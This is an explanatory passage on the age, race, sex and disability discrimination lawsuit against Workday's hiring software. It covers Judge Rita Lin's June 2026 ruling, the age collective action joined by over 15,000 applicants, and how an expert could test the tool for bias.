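Mobley's own record is weak evidence of bias. If each application to a popular job has a 2% chance of success, about 13% of people who send 100 applications will be rejected every time. A rejection within minutes suggests that software made the decision, but not that the decision was unfair, since a simple rule about a required licence would be just as fast.

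On 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss several of the claims against Workday. Lin allowed a claim that the software uses signs such as employment gaps to screen out people with disabilities. Lin also ruled that California law can apply to applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly directed the conduct from its headquarters there. Claims involving Black applicants, women and people over 40 also remain, but Lin dismissed one about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. At this stage a judge asks whether the alleged conduct would break the law if it happened, so the ruling is not evidence that the allegations are true.

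The age claim is a collective action, in which people with similar complaints can join a single case. Lin gave it preliminary approval in May 2025. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that more than 15,000 applicants have joined, and that Workday filed a motion on 10 November to break it up. If the motion succeeds, members would have to bring their own cases. A hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

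Workday's software was used to reject about 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period, according to court filings. That figure measures how widely employers use the platform. It includes rejections made by people and doesn't show how many rejections an AI tool influenced.

An expert with access to the records behind those rejections could settle much of the dispute. For each position, the expert could compare selection rates for applicants over and under 40, leaving out decisions in which the AI played no part. Where the records don't include age, the expert could estimate it from graduation dates, with some error. The expert could also run matched résumés through the tool, changing only the dates or adding a gap in employment, and would need to test each employer's settings separately.
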